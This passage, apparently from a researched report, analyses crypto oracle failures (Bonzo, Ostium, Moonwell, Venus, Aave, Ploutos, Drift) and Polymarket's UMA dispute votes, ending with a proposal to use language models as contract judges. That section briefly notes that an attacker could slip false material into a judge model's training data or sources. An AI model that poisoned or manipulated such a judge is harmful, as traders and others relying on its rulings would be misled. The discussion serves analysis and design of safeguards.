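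A circuit breaker would also have stopped the false price, even with a valid signature, because no token's price rises a trillionfold between two updates. Bonzo had no circuit breaker in force and no second price source for SAUCE, although it used Chainlink for other assets. The false price stood for 45 minutes, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after a correct price replaced it. Meanwhile, a second wallet borrowed about $1 million, then contacted the team and promised to return it. Bonzo's foundation later announced that it would fund users' full recovery with help from a Hedera Foundation facility, according to the security firm QuillAudits.

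Supra fixed the same flaw in its verifier on 11 other blockchains between 29 June and 3 July, before the attack, but updated the one on Hedera only after the theft. Protos' *Supra patched oracle on 11 other chains before $9M Hedera exploit* relies for this on an outside developer, Tomachi Anura, who traced the changes on public ledgers. Supra's incident report does not mention the earlier fixes, and the company had not answered Protos's questions when the article appeared.

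Supra's chief executive, Josh Tobkin, blamed AI-assisted hacking for finding a flaw that people had missed for two years. He may be right, but neither Protos nor Rekt reports any evidence from him, and the eleven updates suggest a simpler possibility. Anyone who compared the old and new code on those chains could have seen the flaw and looked for a chain that still ran the old version.

### Ostium: prices the attacker approved

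On Ostium, an exchange on Arbitrum, traders bet on the prices of stocks, commodities and currencies, including bitcoin. A shared pool of depositors' money pays the traders who win. On 15 July 2026 (UTC), four days after the Bonzo theft, an attacker opened bets and closed them immediately at prices they chose.

The attacker first tested the method with a 100 USDC stake and made a profit of about 898 USDC. At 100-fold leverage, a false 9% difference between the opening and closing prices would be enough for that, so the prices need not have been as extreme as SAUCE's. A circuit breaker that would easily have stopped the attack on Bonzo might not have caught this one. The attacker then took 11.9 million USDC in one batch and the rest in six more rounds.

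Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* (2026) reported early loss estimates from $18 million to over $23 million, and said security firms suspected that someone had stolen the private key of the oracle's signer. Ostium's post-mortem, as described in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), puts the loss at 23.75 million USDC. It attributes the theft to unauthorised access to systems outside the blockchain, through which the attacker submitted fraudulent bitcoin prices by routes the contracts already recognised. It reports no evidence of a flaw in the contracts.

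These accounts are compatible, but The Block's summary doesn't specify whether the attacker copied a key or only gained control of a machine that could sign with it. The contracts could not have distinguished the two cases. The distinction matters for the repair because changing the key stops a thief who copied it but not one who still controls the machine.

### When several verifiers fail together

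LayerZero argues in its report that a second required verifier would have forced the attackers to corrupt two sets of signers, servers or data sources at the same time. That is true only if the verifiers don't share them. If both read the same nodes, the attackers can deceive both by altering those nodes once.

If two verifiers each have a 1% chance of signing something false in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If a tenth of each verifier's risk instead comes from a cause they share, such as a common data provider, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.11%, nearly eleven times as high. With a third verifier that has the same dependence, the chance that all three fail is still about 0.10%, because the shared cause makes them all fail. Several AI judges built on the same underlying model could share failures in this way.

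Shared software is an equally serious problem. ChainSecurity, another security firm, found a flaw in a code library that several bridges and similar services relied on to check proofs about Ethereum. The flaw let an attacker forge a proof that a stored value was absent and therefore zero, which could falsify prices and voting power. Any number of verifiers running that library would have accepted the same forged proof. ChainSecurity says all known affected services have fixed it.

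Using several oracles doesn't guarantee independent checks on a price either. Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw reported to the bitcoin-based finance service that April. An attacker could register as an oracle and immediately publish any bitcoin price without the other oracles' agreement. The operators paused the system.

LayerZero's changes address several of these dependencies. Its verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone, and it now draws on data from different companies, hosting services and regions. The company has promised to require at least three verifiers by default. It is also writing a second version of its verifier software in another programming language, and will require both versions to approve a message. This should catch a bug in one version, but LayerZero will run both, so an intruder with enough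 access to the company might still control both.

Requiring more verifiers also makes a bridge easier to stop. If a bridge needs three verifiers and each is independently offline 1% of the time, the bridge is unavailable about 3% of the time. In April, LayerZero's verifier avoided this sort of interruption by continuing with whichever nodes still answered, so the attackers could remove the honest nodes by flooding them with traffic. If it had stopped signing, honest users would have waited an hour or two for the flood to end.

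## Moonwell and Venus: wrong settings and slow repairs

KelpDAO, Bonzo Lend and Ostium lost money because attackers got a false report past their checks. A lender can also lose money without market manipulation or a break-in, if someone connects its contract to the wrong number or sets a price feed to stop at the wrong value. In February 2026, a routine update at the lending service Moonwell priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. In May 2022, a price feed at Venus, another lending service, stopped near a preset minimum while the real price kept falling.

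### One missing multiplication

Moonwell accepts cbETH as collateral. The exchange Coinbase issues this token, which stands for ether that earns rewards. The rewards build up inside the token, so one cbETH buys about 1.12 ETH. A contract that needs a dollar price has to combine two feeds. With ether at roughly $1,960, the sum is:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × $1,960 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

The update left out the second feed. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate", so the contract treated 1.12 as a price in dollars. Numbers on a blockchain carry no units, and $1.12 is a plausible token price. The crop insurance contract that took tenths of a millimetre for millimetres had the same kind of fault. It could also occur in an AI rule meant to allow harmful answers to 0.1% of test questions. If a programmer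 entered 0.1 in software that expects a fraction, the rule would allow 10%.

The new settings took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, and automated liquidators acted in the same block. Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The contract now valued the deposit at $11.20. A liquidator could pay off about $11 of the debt and take all 10 cbETH. The borrower kept the $10,000 but lost collateral worth $22,000, and Moonwell's depositors were left with an unsecured claim for about $9,989.

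Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in this way, worth about $2.4 million on the market but about $1,200 at the reported price. Other users deposited a little collateral, borrowed cbETH valued at $1.12 apiece and kept it.

Moonwell's bad debt, meaning loans that nobody will repay because no collateral is left, came to about $1.78 million across eleven assets. According to Rekt, $1.03 million of this was in cbETH. Most of the cbETH debt probably came from users who borrowed cbETH against little collateral, since a fall in its reported price doesn't put existing cbETH borrowers at risk of liquidation.

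The borrowers' losses are a separate sum. MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) reports that Moonwell counted about $2.68 million in net losses among roughly 181 borrowers. This is more than the cbETH was worth, perhaps because borrowers with mixed collateral lost other assets too. Moonwell proposed to pay the borrowers $310,000 first and the rest out of future revenue.

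### Who approved the change

A Moonwell contributor submitted the change as pull request 578, a proposal to merge new code into the project's shared copy. The pull request listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, as co-author. The update was meant to give Moonwell some of the profit that liquidators make when a price changes. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed the four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the code, and 99.1% of the votes cast by token holders were in favour.

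Much of the early commentary blamed Claude. Rekt lists what the model contributed: a correction to how the code validated a number, a way to skip a duplicate step, the removal of an unused line, and a test that the reported price is greater than zero. The missing multiplication isn't on that list. Rekt concludes that Claude introduced the error, but the evidence shows only that Claude failed to notice it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed the model later softened his criticism, noting that senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell for insufficient testing.

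A price of $1.12 is greater than zero, so it passes the test that Claude added. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy told critics that automated tests normally catch such errors whoever wrote the code, but that Moonwell had no test of whether a price was plausible. Such a test would run the update on a private copy of the blockchain, read the new price, and fail if it differed from the old one by more than a few per cent. Two AI tools, the human reviewers and the voters all had the chance to read the code, but apparently none compared its output with the market price, so another reader might have missed the error too.

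### What Moonwell could limit at once

Moonwell's monitoring caught the discrepancy, and four minutes after the change its risk manager, Anthias Labs, cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01. This did not require a vote, and it stopped people from borrowing underpriced cbETH. But it did not protect people who already had loans against cbETH, because their liquidations depended on the price. Correcting the price required a vote by token holders followed by a timelock. Moonwell said the two steps took five days together and that it could not bypass them, so the earliest possible repair was about 20 February.

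It is unclear how much the five-day delay cost. Rekt writes that liquidators had taken all 1,096 cbETH before the manager acted, in which case a faster repair would have saved little. But according to Moonwell's post-mortem, liquidations continued afterwards, and the recovery plan covers liquidations up to 18 February. The delay should also have helped Moonwell before the accident, since the faulty update probably went through the same procedure as a repair, and anyone could then have inspected it for several days before it took effect.

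In August 2026, an attacker manipulated the price of a token called MAMO and drained almost $9 million from Moonwell. The first remedy was again to limit borrowing. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports that Moonwell cut every borrowing limit to one wei, the smallest unit that the contracts count. The security firm Blockaid had flagged the attack about an hour after it began, and by then the limits could only prevent further losses.

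### Venus and the price floor

LUNA, the token of the Terra blockchain, fell from a peak of almost $120 to fractions of a cent in a little over a month in spring 2022. Venus accepted LUNA as collateral and took its price from a Chainlink feed, which had a fixed minimum of $0.10, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*. In The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, Chainlink explains that the minimum protects against flash crashes (sudden falls that soon reverse) and market manipulation. Without one, somebody who briefly pushed a price to almost nothing could liquidate sound loans, much as the bots did at Moonwell.

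Venus Protocol says the feed stopped at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May with the price at $0.107, presumably the last value it published before the market price fell below the feed's minimum. LUNA kept trading, and four hours later it was worth about $0.01. Suppose a lender allowed loans of half the collateral's value. Someone could have spent $1,000 on 100,000 LUNA, pledged them at a reported value of $10,700, borrowed $5,350 and never repaid. The trade would have been profitable as soon as the market price fell below half the reported price, or about $0.053.

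The borrowers only needed to notice that the feed had stopped. Unlike Eisenberg at Mango Markets, they didn't have to move any price, so their cost of corruption was close to zero.

Venus's staff became aware of the gap about four hours after it opened. They paused the whole service nearly two hours later, at roughly 15:15, when the shortfall was about $14.2 million. Venus said it had caught the issue quickly, but the pause came almost six hours after the feed stopped. Blizz Finance, a lender that used the same feed, lost everything it held. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* puts that loss at around $8.3 million and quotes Blizz as saying it had no treasury and did not intend to reopen.

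Venus Protocol announced several changes:

- Monitoring would alert the operators when a feed had not responded for a certain number of blocks, or when its price differed too much from the market.
- A fallback feed would then take over.
- If no fallback existed, a fail-safe would pause the market for that token alone.
- Venus would list no new tokens until all of this was in place.

Venus planned to cover the shortfall over time from a $15 million risk fund. It also had a timelock, so the service could not reopen until 48 hours after token holders voted to reopen it.

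OpenZeppelin describes a later Venus oracle design in which one contract collects prices from Binance, Chainlink and Pyth, along with an averaged price from the blockchain exchange PancakeSwap. A second contract, the BoundValidator, checks whether these prices are trustworthy before Venus uses the result.

### When the absurd price is true

Moonwell's oracle also malfunctioned in November 2025, three months before the cbETH error. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, it priced one wrsETH, a form of KelpDAO's token, at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker borrowed against that price within 30 seconds. An upper limit of 2 ETH would have blocked the price and done no harm, because a token backed by ether should not be worth many times as much as ether.

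A limit on price falls is harder to set. The reported price of cbETH fell by 99.95% in February, and the true price of LUNA fell by more than 99.99% in 2022. A rule that rejected any fall over 99% would have protected Moonwell's borrowers but left Venus's depositors exposed to the same trade.

The two falls differed in ways that software can check. The reported price of cbETH collapsed in a single update while it still traded at about $2,200 on exchanges, whereas LUNA fell over days and on every exchange. A limit on how much a price can change per update would probably have blocked the cbETH price but accepted most of LUNA's fall. Comparing each price with a second live price, as Venus's newer design does, would have flagged both errors.

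The contract then needs a rule for what to do when prices disagree. If it keeps using the last accepted price, it repeats the mistake made with LUNA. If it stops all activity, liquidations stop too. Pausing new loans while still accepting repayments is safer, but the rule must still specify whether to liquidate existing loans. Liquidating on a falsely low price unfairly takes collateral from borrowers, while waiting when the low price is correct exposes depositors to losses.

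A limit can also be set wrongly. On 10 March 2026, a wrongly set limit caused Aave to liquidate sound loans. wstETH, another token for ether that earns rewards, gains value slowly, so Aave's software capped its exchange rate. The cap started from a recorded rate and rose at a set pace. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* reports that a newly deployed automated agent changed the cap and so undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that the rate and the time recorded with it did not match, and that 34 accounts lost their collateral as a result.

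Rekt's *Aave* adds that the update went from input to execution within one block, without manual review. The damage was far smaller than at Moonwell relative to the sums involved. Liquidators took about $26.6 million in collateral but paid nearly its full value, so the loss came to 345 ETH and left no bad debt. Chaos Labs, which ran the agent, accepts responsibility in its *Post-Mortem* and points to thousands of earlier updates without an incident. Those updates are weak evidence about the agent, which had only just gone into service.

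### One block at Ploutos

Moonwell's manager reacted in four minutes, which is fast for people. Ploutos Money, a lender built on a copy of Aave's code, had about 12 seconds to react. On 26 February 2026 someone changed its settings on Ethereum so that the dollar token USDC took its price from the bitcoin feed. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) places the change in block 24538896 and the theft in the next block, 24538897. The attacker deposited 8.88 USDC and borrowed 187.3 ETH, a loss of about $390,000. If bitcoin was at $65,000, the contract would have valued that deposit at $577,000.

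The attacker also paid about 5.6 ETH to whoever assembled the block, presumably to get in before anyone else who had seen the mistake.

The Ploutos exploit may not have resulted from a mistake. Hemi's *Addressing the Ploutos Protocol Exploit* (2026), from one of the blockchains where Ploutos operated, reports that attackers emptied the protocol on five chains, partly by pointing its oracles at malicious contracts and partly by creating unbacked collateral tokens. The Ploutos website and code pages then went offline without explanation. The attack looks like the work of someone who controlled the settings, and many commentators suspected an insider.

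BlockSec suggests instead that the attacker was watching for changes to the settings. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* somewhat supports this, citing a pseudonymous investigator who linked the exploiter to at least four other thefts, two of them from Moonwell. An outsider scanning many lenders could have found the error on Ethereum, but this theory explains the malicious contracts on other chains less well.

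Bots search for such errors. According to Dedaub's *Rho Markets Incident*, one bot exploited a misconfigured oracle at the lender Rho Markets and left about $7.5 million in bad debt. The bot's operator offered to return everything if the team first admitted that it had made a configuration error and had not been hacked.

### What a timelock costs and what it prevents

BlockSec advises lenders to require several people's signatures or a timelock for changes like the one at Ploutos. With a two-day timelock, the bitcoin feed would have been public for two days before it could do any harm. Depositors could have withdrawn their money in that time if the operators had refused to cancel the change.

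Drift, a financial service on the Solana blockchain, had given up this protection before thieves took about $280 million from it in April 2026. The figure is from the company's statement in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) quotes the investigators TRM Labs, who found that the thieves had tricked members of Drift's Security Council into signing hidden authorisations in advance. The council had also moved to a timelock of zero, so the thieves could use their new powers at once. The thieves had created a token with a few thousand dollars of trading behind it, and Drift's oracles accepted it as collateral worth hundreds of millions.

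Less than six weeks after the cbETH error, Moonwell benefited from slow procedures. In March 2026 someone spent about $1,800 on 40 million voting tokens in one of its older deployments and proposed to take control of contracts holding about $1.08 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). The vote ran until 27 March, which gave other holders time to oppose the proposal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* reported 68% of votes against it while voting was still open, though some feared the attacker was holding back more tokens. Beanstalk's token holders had no time to respond because a borrower could vote and take the money within seconds.

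A lender can roughly estimate whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose it installs a wrong setting every two years, the error costs $200,000 a day, and repairs take five days. The delay then costs an average of $500,000 a year. Suppose also that a malicious change would cause a $50 million loss, and that the delay cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. The delay then saves an average of $750,000 a year, which is more than it costs. With $25 million at stake, it would save only $375,000 and would not be worthwhile. These figures are invented, and a real lender would have to guess most of them. The calculation also assumes that losses build up steadily, whereas most of the damage at Moonwell may have happened in the first four minutes.

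The delay can be shorter for changes that reduce risk. Moonwell can lower its borrowing limits and Venus can pause immediately, while changes that expose depositors to more risk have to wait. A rule about AI could likewise allow a restriction to be restored immediately but lifted only after a delay. Emergency powers can be much broader, like those Arbitrum's council used to move the KelpDAO thief's ether, but then depositors have to trust whoever holds those powers.

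A narrower power might have been enough at Moonwell, one that let a guardian restore the last working price setting without a vote. A thief who captured this power could only bring back an old feed. That would be risky if the feed had since become unsafe, but much less risky than letting the thief choose a new one.

Moonwell could also have avoided the emergency by building the plausibility test into the update. The transaction that installs a new feed can compare the new price with the old one and fail if they differ by more than, say, 5%. Moonwell would then have kept valuing cbETH at about $2,200 during the five days the contributors needed to correct the code and hold another vote.

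## Polymarket's disputed markets: voting on what a condition means

Anyone could tell that Moonwell's $1.12 price was wrong by comparing it with what the token sold for. Many questions on Polymarket can't be checked this way. Whether two countries have "agreed" to a deal, or whether a certain jacket counts as a suit, depends on what the words mean, and someone has to decide before the market can pay. Polymarket sends disputed cases to an outside service called UMA, where holders of a cryptocurrency token, also called UMA, vote on the answer.

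### How the optimistic oracle works

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a claim backed by a deposit unless someone disputes it within a set period. Polymarket's *Resolution*, a page of its documentation, gives the steps:

1. When a result seems clear, anyone can propose it by putting down a deposit, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
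3. After a first dispute, someone makes a second proposal, and people can dispute that one too.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the token holders. They debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.
5. Whoever was right, according to the vote, gets their deposit back plus half of their opponent's.

Voters can also decide that a proposal came too early, or split the market so that each side receives 50 cents per contract. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

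A disputer risks $750 to gain $375, so someone without a bet should dispute only if they think they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. The system therefore relies on people who do have bets. Suppose a trader owns 100,000 Yes contracts in a little-watched market where the true answer is No. A false proposal costs the trader $750 if anyone disputes it and brings in $100,000 if nobody does, so it is worth trying if the chance that nobody disputes it within two hours is above about 0.75%. Holders of No contracts protect against this, because they would lose everything if the false proposal stood and so have good reason to watch.

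UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds. It uses a two-stage secret ballot like the one in the SchellingCoin proposal. People who vote with the minority pay a penalty, which is meant to push voters towards the correct answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* post calls this a Keynesian beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a competition in which each judge tries to pick the face that the other judges will pick. The post also describes a second incentive. The token loses value if people stop trusting the oracle, so every holder has some reason to want honest results. Both incentives work well when the answer is obvious. When it isn't, a voter who wants to avoid the penalty has to guess how the others will vote, and the best clue may be a statement from Polymarket, which sometimes clarifies a market's rules after trading has begun. According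 to Astral Codex Ten, voters almost always follow these clarifications.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached an official agreement.

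Suspicion fell on an account that CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* names as BornTooLate.Eth, which held over 1.3 million UMA tokens. The article adds that nobody seems to have made much money. The biggest winner took home about $55,000. The account had been buying tokens for more than a year, and a holding of that size would have cost over $2 million. A 3% fall in the token's price would therefore have cost its owner more than the biggest winner made. If this was an attack for profit, it was a poor one, unless the owner hoped to repeat it.

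Astral Codex Ten gives a different account. Voters had already considered a tentative agreement in February and ruled that it didn't count. In March, a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then argued that the February agreement had counted after all. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to change course. The company then switched its recommendation to Yes, and the final vote was 99% Yes.

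Both accounts may be partly true, since a large holder could have joined the group or started it. The 99% tally doesn't show how much one holder mattered, because the penalty gives voters a reason to join the side that seems to be winning. For the same reason, a nearly unanimous vote is weak evidence that an answer is obvious.

Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too early and "against the expectations of our users", as quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. It defended the voting process and refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". Searches in October 2026 found no official UMA statement about the vote.

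### Zelensky's suit

President Zelensky has dressed mostly in military style since Russia's invasion and has said he won't wear a suit until the war is over. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), a study of disputed markets, describes a Polymarket market on whether he would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The study puts the trading volume at over $200 million, while The Defiant (2026) gives $237 million.

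Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Traders proposed both Yes and No, other traders disputed each proposal, and the question went to the token holders, who settled on No.

According to Astral Codex Ten, voters were supposed to respect both their earlier ruling and the consensus of the media, and the two conflicted. Zelensky had worn a similar jacket to the Pope's funeral that spring, when most news organisations declined to call it a suit and the oracle ruled No. By the summer, some of the press was using the word "suit", and voters changed sides several times. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. The answer could therefore depend on whether voters used the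 technical definition, ordinary usage or press coverage, and the facts of the case could not show which to use.

Traders who had bet on Yes blamed the voters. Vasileva's *The Polymarket community is raising awareness about an oracle attack* reports accusations that UMA holders had captured the decision, and Wen and colleagues add complaints that too few people controlled the vote. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied any manipulation. Astral Codex Ten describes the mineral deal as a breakdown and the suit as an honest dispute over ambiguous rules. That seems right, because no mineral agreement existed in March 2025 on any ordinary reading, while either answer about the suit was defensible.

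Other markets have also been disputed over the meaning of a word. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes one about Polymarket's own American launch, and Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) describes one of the largest. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, covers two more.

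| Question | What the dispute was about | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would Israel and Hezbollah reach a ceasefire? | Whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government covered Hezbollah | Yes, with 87% of the vote | Mint |
| Would a livestreamer announce a pregnancy? | Whether his announcement was "credible" | Yes | Mint |
| Would the US invade Venezuela? | Whether bombing the country and seizing its president was an "invasion" | No | Astral Codex Ten |
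| Would Polymarket's US site go live in 2025? | Whether opening it to a few testers made it "live" | Went to a vote in December 2025 | Bloomberg |
| Would there be a peace deal with Iran? | Whether an interim agreement was "permanent" peace | Unsettled in mid-June 2026 | Dina |

The Venezuela rule defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The argument then shifted to the words "intended" and "control". After the raid, the US government announced that it would run the country, but it later softened that claim.

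### How many markets end in dispute

Wen and colleagues downloaded all 140,582 events on Polymarket on 27 October 2025 and found that traders had disputed 558 of them, or 0.4%. Trading volume in the disputed events was about $972 million, and the suit market alone would account for more than a fifth of it. Volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so less money than that depended on the answers. Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed events, politics 20.4% and crypto 16.7%.

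The researchers also tested whether the wording of a rule reveals that a dispute is coming. They gave language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, and the best model sorted 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. (Models with web access did much better at reproducing the votes once a dispute had begun.) The models may have been poor at spotting loose wording, but it is also plausible, as the researchers suggest, that most disputes arise when events turn out in a way that nobody had in mind when writing the rule. For example, "suit" would have looked clear enough if Zelensky had only ever worn clothes that were obviously suits or obviously not.

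Disputes have since become more common. Mint reports more than 1,150 disputed bets in 2026 by about May, more than in all of 2025. According to Briefs (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg analysis, traders contested 230 contracts in April, with a combined volume of over $1 billion. Wen and colleagues found fewer disputes in the site's whole history up to the previous October, but they counted events, which can contain several contracts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote.

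### What "accurate" means when the vote decides

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, puts the human oracle's overall accuracy at 98.2%. The remaining 1.8% is nine times the share of contracts that reach a vote. If the accuracy figure covers all contracts, most errors must be in markets that token holders never voted on, so the figure measures the accuracy of proposers and disputers far more than that of voters.

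For a football score or an election, a researcher can check voters' accuracy by looking up the result. That doesn't work for the suit market, because the voters' decision is itself the official outcome, so they score 100% when measured against it. A more informative test would give the same evidence to separate groups of voters who didn't know what the other groups had decided, and count how often the groups agreed. If half the groups said Yes, a high accuracy score would mean little for questions of that kind.

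On rare occasions, Polymarket has overruled the voters. When traders bet on whether the president's son Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, nearly all the votes went to No, but Polymarket declared the evidence of his involvement "conclusive", CoinDesk reports. Polymarket can therefore override even a large majority of token holders when it chooses to.

### Voters with bets

Token holders can vote on markets they have bet on. The Journal's investigation found that at least 60% of active UMA voters over the previous year had links to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

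Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. That share is too far above the Journal's one in five for chance in a sample of 50 to explain. The two papers probably counted different things, since the Journal's figure is a share of all disputes, and some disputes end before any vote.

Every voter Barron's found with a bet had voted in line with it. This alone doesn't show that the bets swayed the votes, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will both buy Yes and vote Yes. But people who bet before the facts were in and then judged honestly would sometimes have to vote against their own bets, and the sample contained no such case.

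The penalty for voting with the minority does little to restrain a voter with a large bet. Suppose a voter considers only the money, not which answer is correct, and faces a $1,000 penalty for ending up on the losing side. The voter thinks Yes has a 30% chance of winning if they vote No and a 35% chance if they vote Yes. The expected penalty is $650 for voting Yes and $300 for voting No, so a voter without a bet chooses No. But for a voter who owns contracts that pay $100,000 if Yes wins, voting Yes adds $5,000 in expected winnings, which far outweighs the extra $350 in expected penalty.

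James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A voter known as Scout acknowledged that he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on, and defended the practice. He argued that voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on research, while people with money at stake study the question properly. In April 2026, UMA.rocks, a start-up that votes on behalf of smaller holders, removed him from its voting committee over alleged market manipulation, which he denied.

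Scout has a point about effort, but a bet rewards arguments for only one side. A trader with $50,000 on Yes will work hard to find every reason for Yes, and the other voters then rely on that research to judge the case. Paying voters for their time, or for reasons that hold up when someone else checks them, would be better, but both are hard to arrange when voters are anonymous.

### What UMA and Polymarket have changed

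Six weeks after the mineral deal vote, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app so that all voters see the same information. This would help voters who might otherwise miss a clarification, but it wouldn't help when one arrives two minutes before the vote ends.

OpenZeppelin has audited a newer version of UMA's oracle for Polymarket, in which only an authorised party can settle undisputed markets, where previously anyone could. Disputed markets still go to the token vote. *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (The Block, October 2026) reported that Polymarket was testing a system able to take results from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, with a provisional start date of 2 November for new markets. Chainlink's feeds suit bets on prices, so using them would leave token holders with fewer cases but a higher proportion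 of hard ones.

None of these changes bars people from voting on their own bets. In March 2026, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" and promised improvements soon, without giving details. Polymarket used to resolve disputes itself, as its rival Kalshi still does, but handed the job to UMA in early 2022, when Polymarket reached a settlement with the US regulator of derivatives markets. Leaving the decisions to token holders supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform not subject to American rules, so taking them back would weaken its legal position.

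### "Safe" as a word in a rule

The conditions in proposals for an AI ban are more like "suit" than a price, because people can disagree about what they mean. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will happen "safely and controllably". If a system had obeyed every order to shut down in testing but its developers couldn't explain why, some scientists would call it controllable and others wouldn't. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. A definition would help in the cases its drafters foresaw. In other cases, people would argue about the words in the definition instead, as happened with Venezuela.

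The comparison breaks down because a judge who declares an AI system safe can be proved wrong by the harm the system later does. Once the voters had decided that Zelensky's outfit wasn't a suit, no later event could prove them wrong, and the traders needed only a final answer. A vote can settle who gets paid or what the law permits without changing how dangerous an AI system is.

Two features of UMA's design would be particularly bad for such a decision. The optimistic oracle accepts a claim if nobody contests it in time, so a developer's claim that its system was safe could stand because the people able to contest it had not seen the evidence. UMA also penalizes voters in the minority, so the first researcher to notice a serious flaw in a system that everyone else considers safe would be penalized for voting against release.

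## Language models as judges of contract conditions

UMA's voters can bet on the questions they decide, and many do. The main attraction of letting a language model settle disputed contracts is that it holds no bets. Andrew Hall, the political economist who described the government shutdown market, proposes this in his article for a16z crypto. The firm invests in blockchain companies and Hall advises blockchain projects, so both would probably gain if prediction markets grow.

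One of his examples is a market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, where people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to Maduro and a "consensus of credible reporting" to the opposition, so the result depended on which source the judges followed.

### Fixing the judge in advance

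Hall's design has four steps:

1. Whoever creates a market writes the condition in ordinary language. They also name an exact version of a language model, the full prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult.
2. They commit these choices to the blockchain, so nobody can change them once trading opens.
3. Traders read everything before betting, and stay away if they don't like it.
4. When the market is due to settle, the model runs with that prompt, and its output determines who gets paid.

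Hall argues that this would remove several weaknesses of the token vote. The model gains nothing from either result, and nobody can bribe it. Nobody could change the official advice in the last two minutes, as a Polymarket employee did in the mineral deal market. An attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or slip false material into its training data long in advance, and Hall expects both to cost more than bribing a voter or editing a map. But editing the Myrnohrad map was itself a way of corrupting a source, so a model told to follow that map would presumably have paid out too.

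He concedes that models misread articles, invent facts and apply rules inconsistently, and that someone could plant stories in small news outlets. If every market used a different model and prompt, traders would struggle to compare contracts. He recommends starting with low-stakes markets and moving towards tested standard settings. People would still choose which models to trust and decide how to handle obviously wrong answers, and handling those answers could bring back some of the discretion the design is meant to remove.

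Hall's main response to the problem of mistakes is that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". Traders who know a model's tendencies can allow for them in their prices. This makes the bets fairer, but the price then partly measures those tendencies. Hall makes the same complaint about the present system, in which prices mix the chance of an event with guesses about how the voters will rule.

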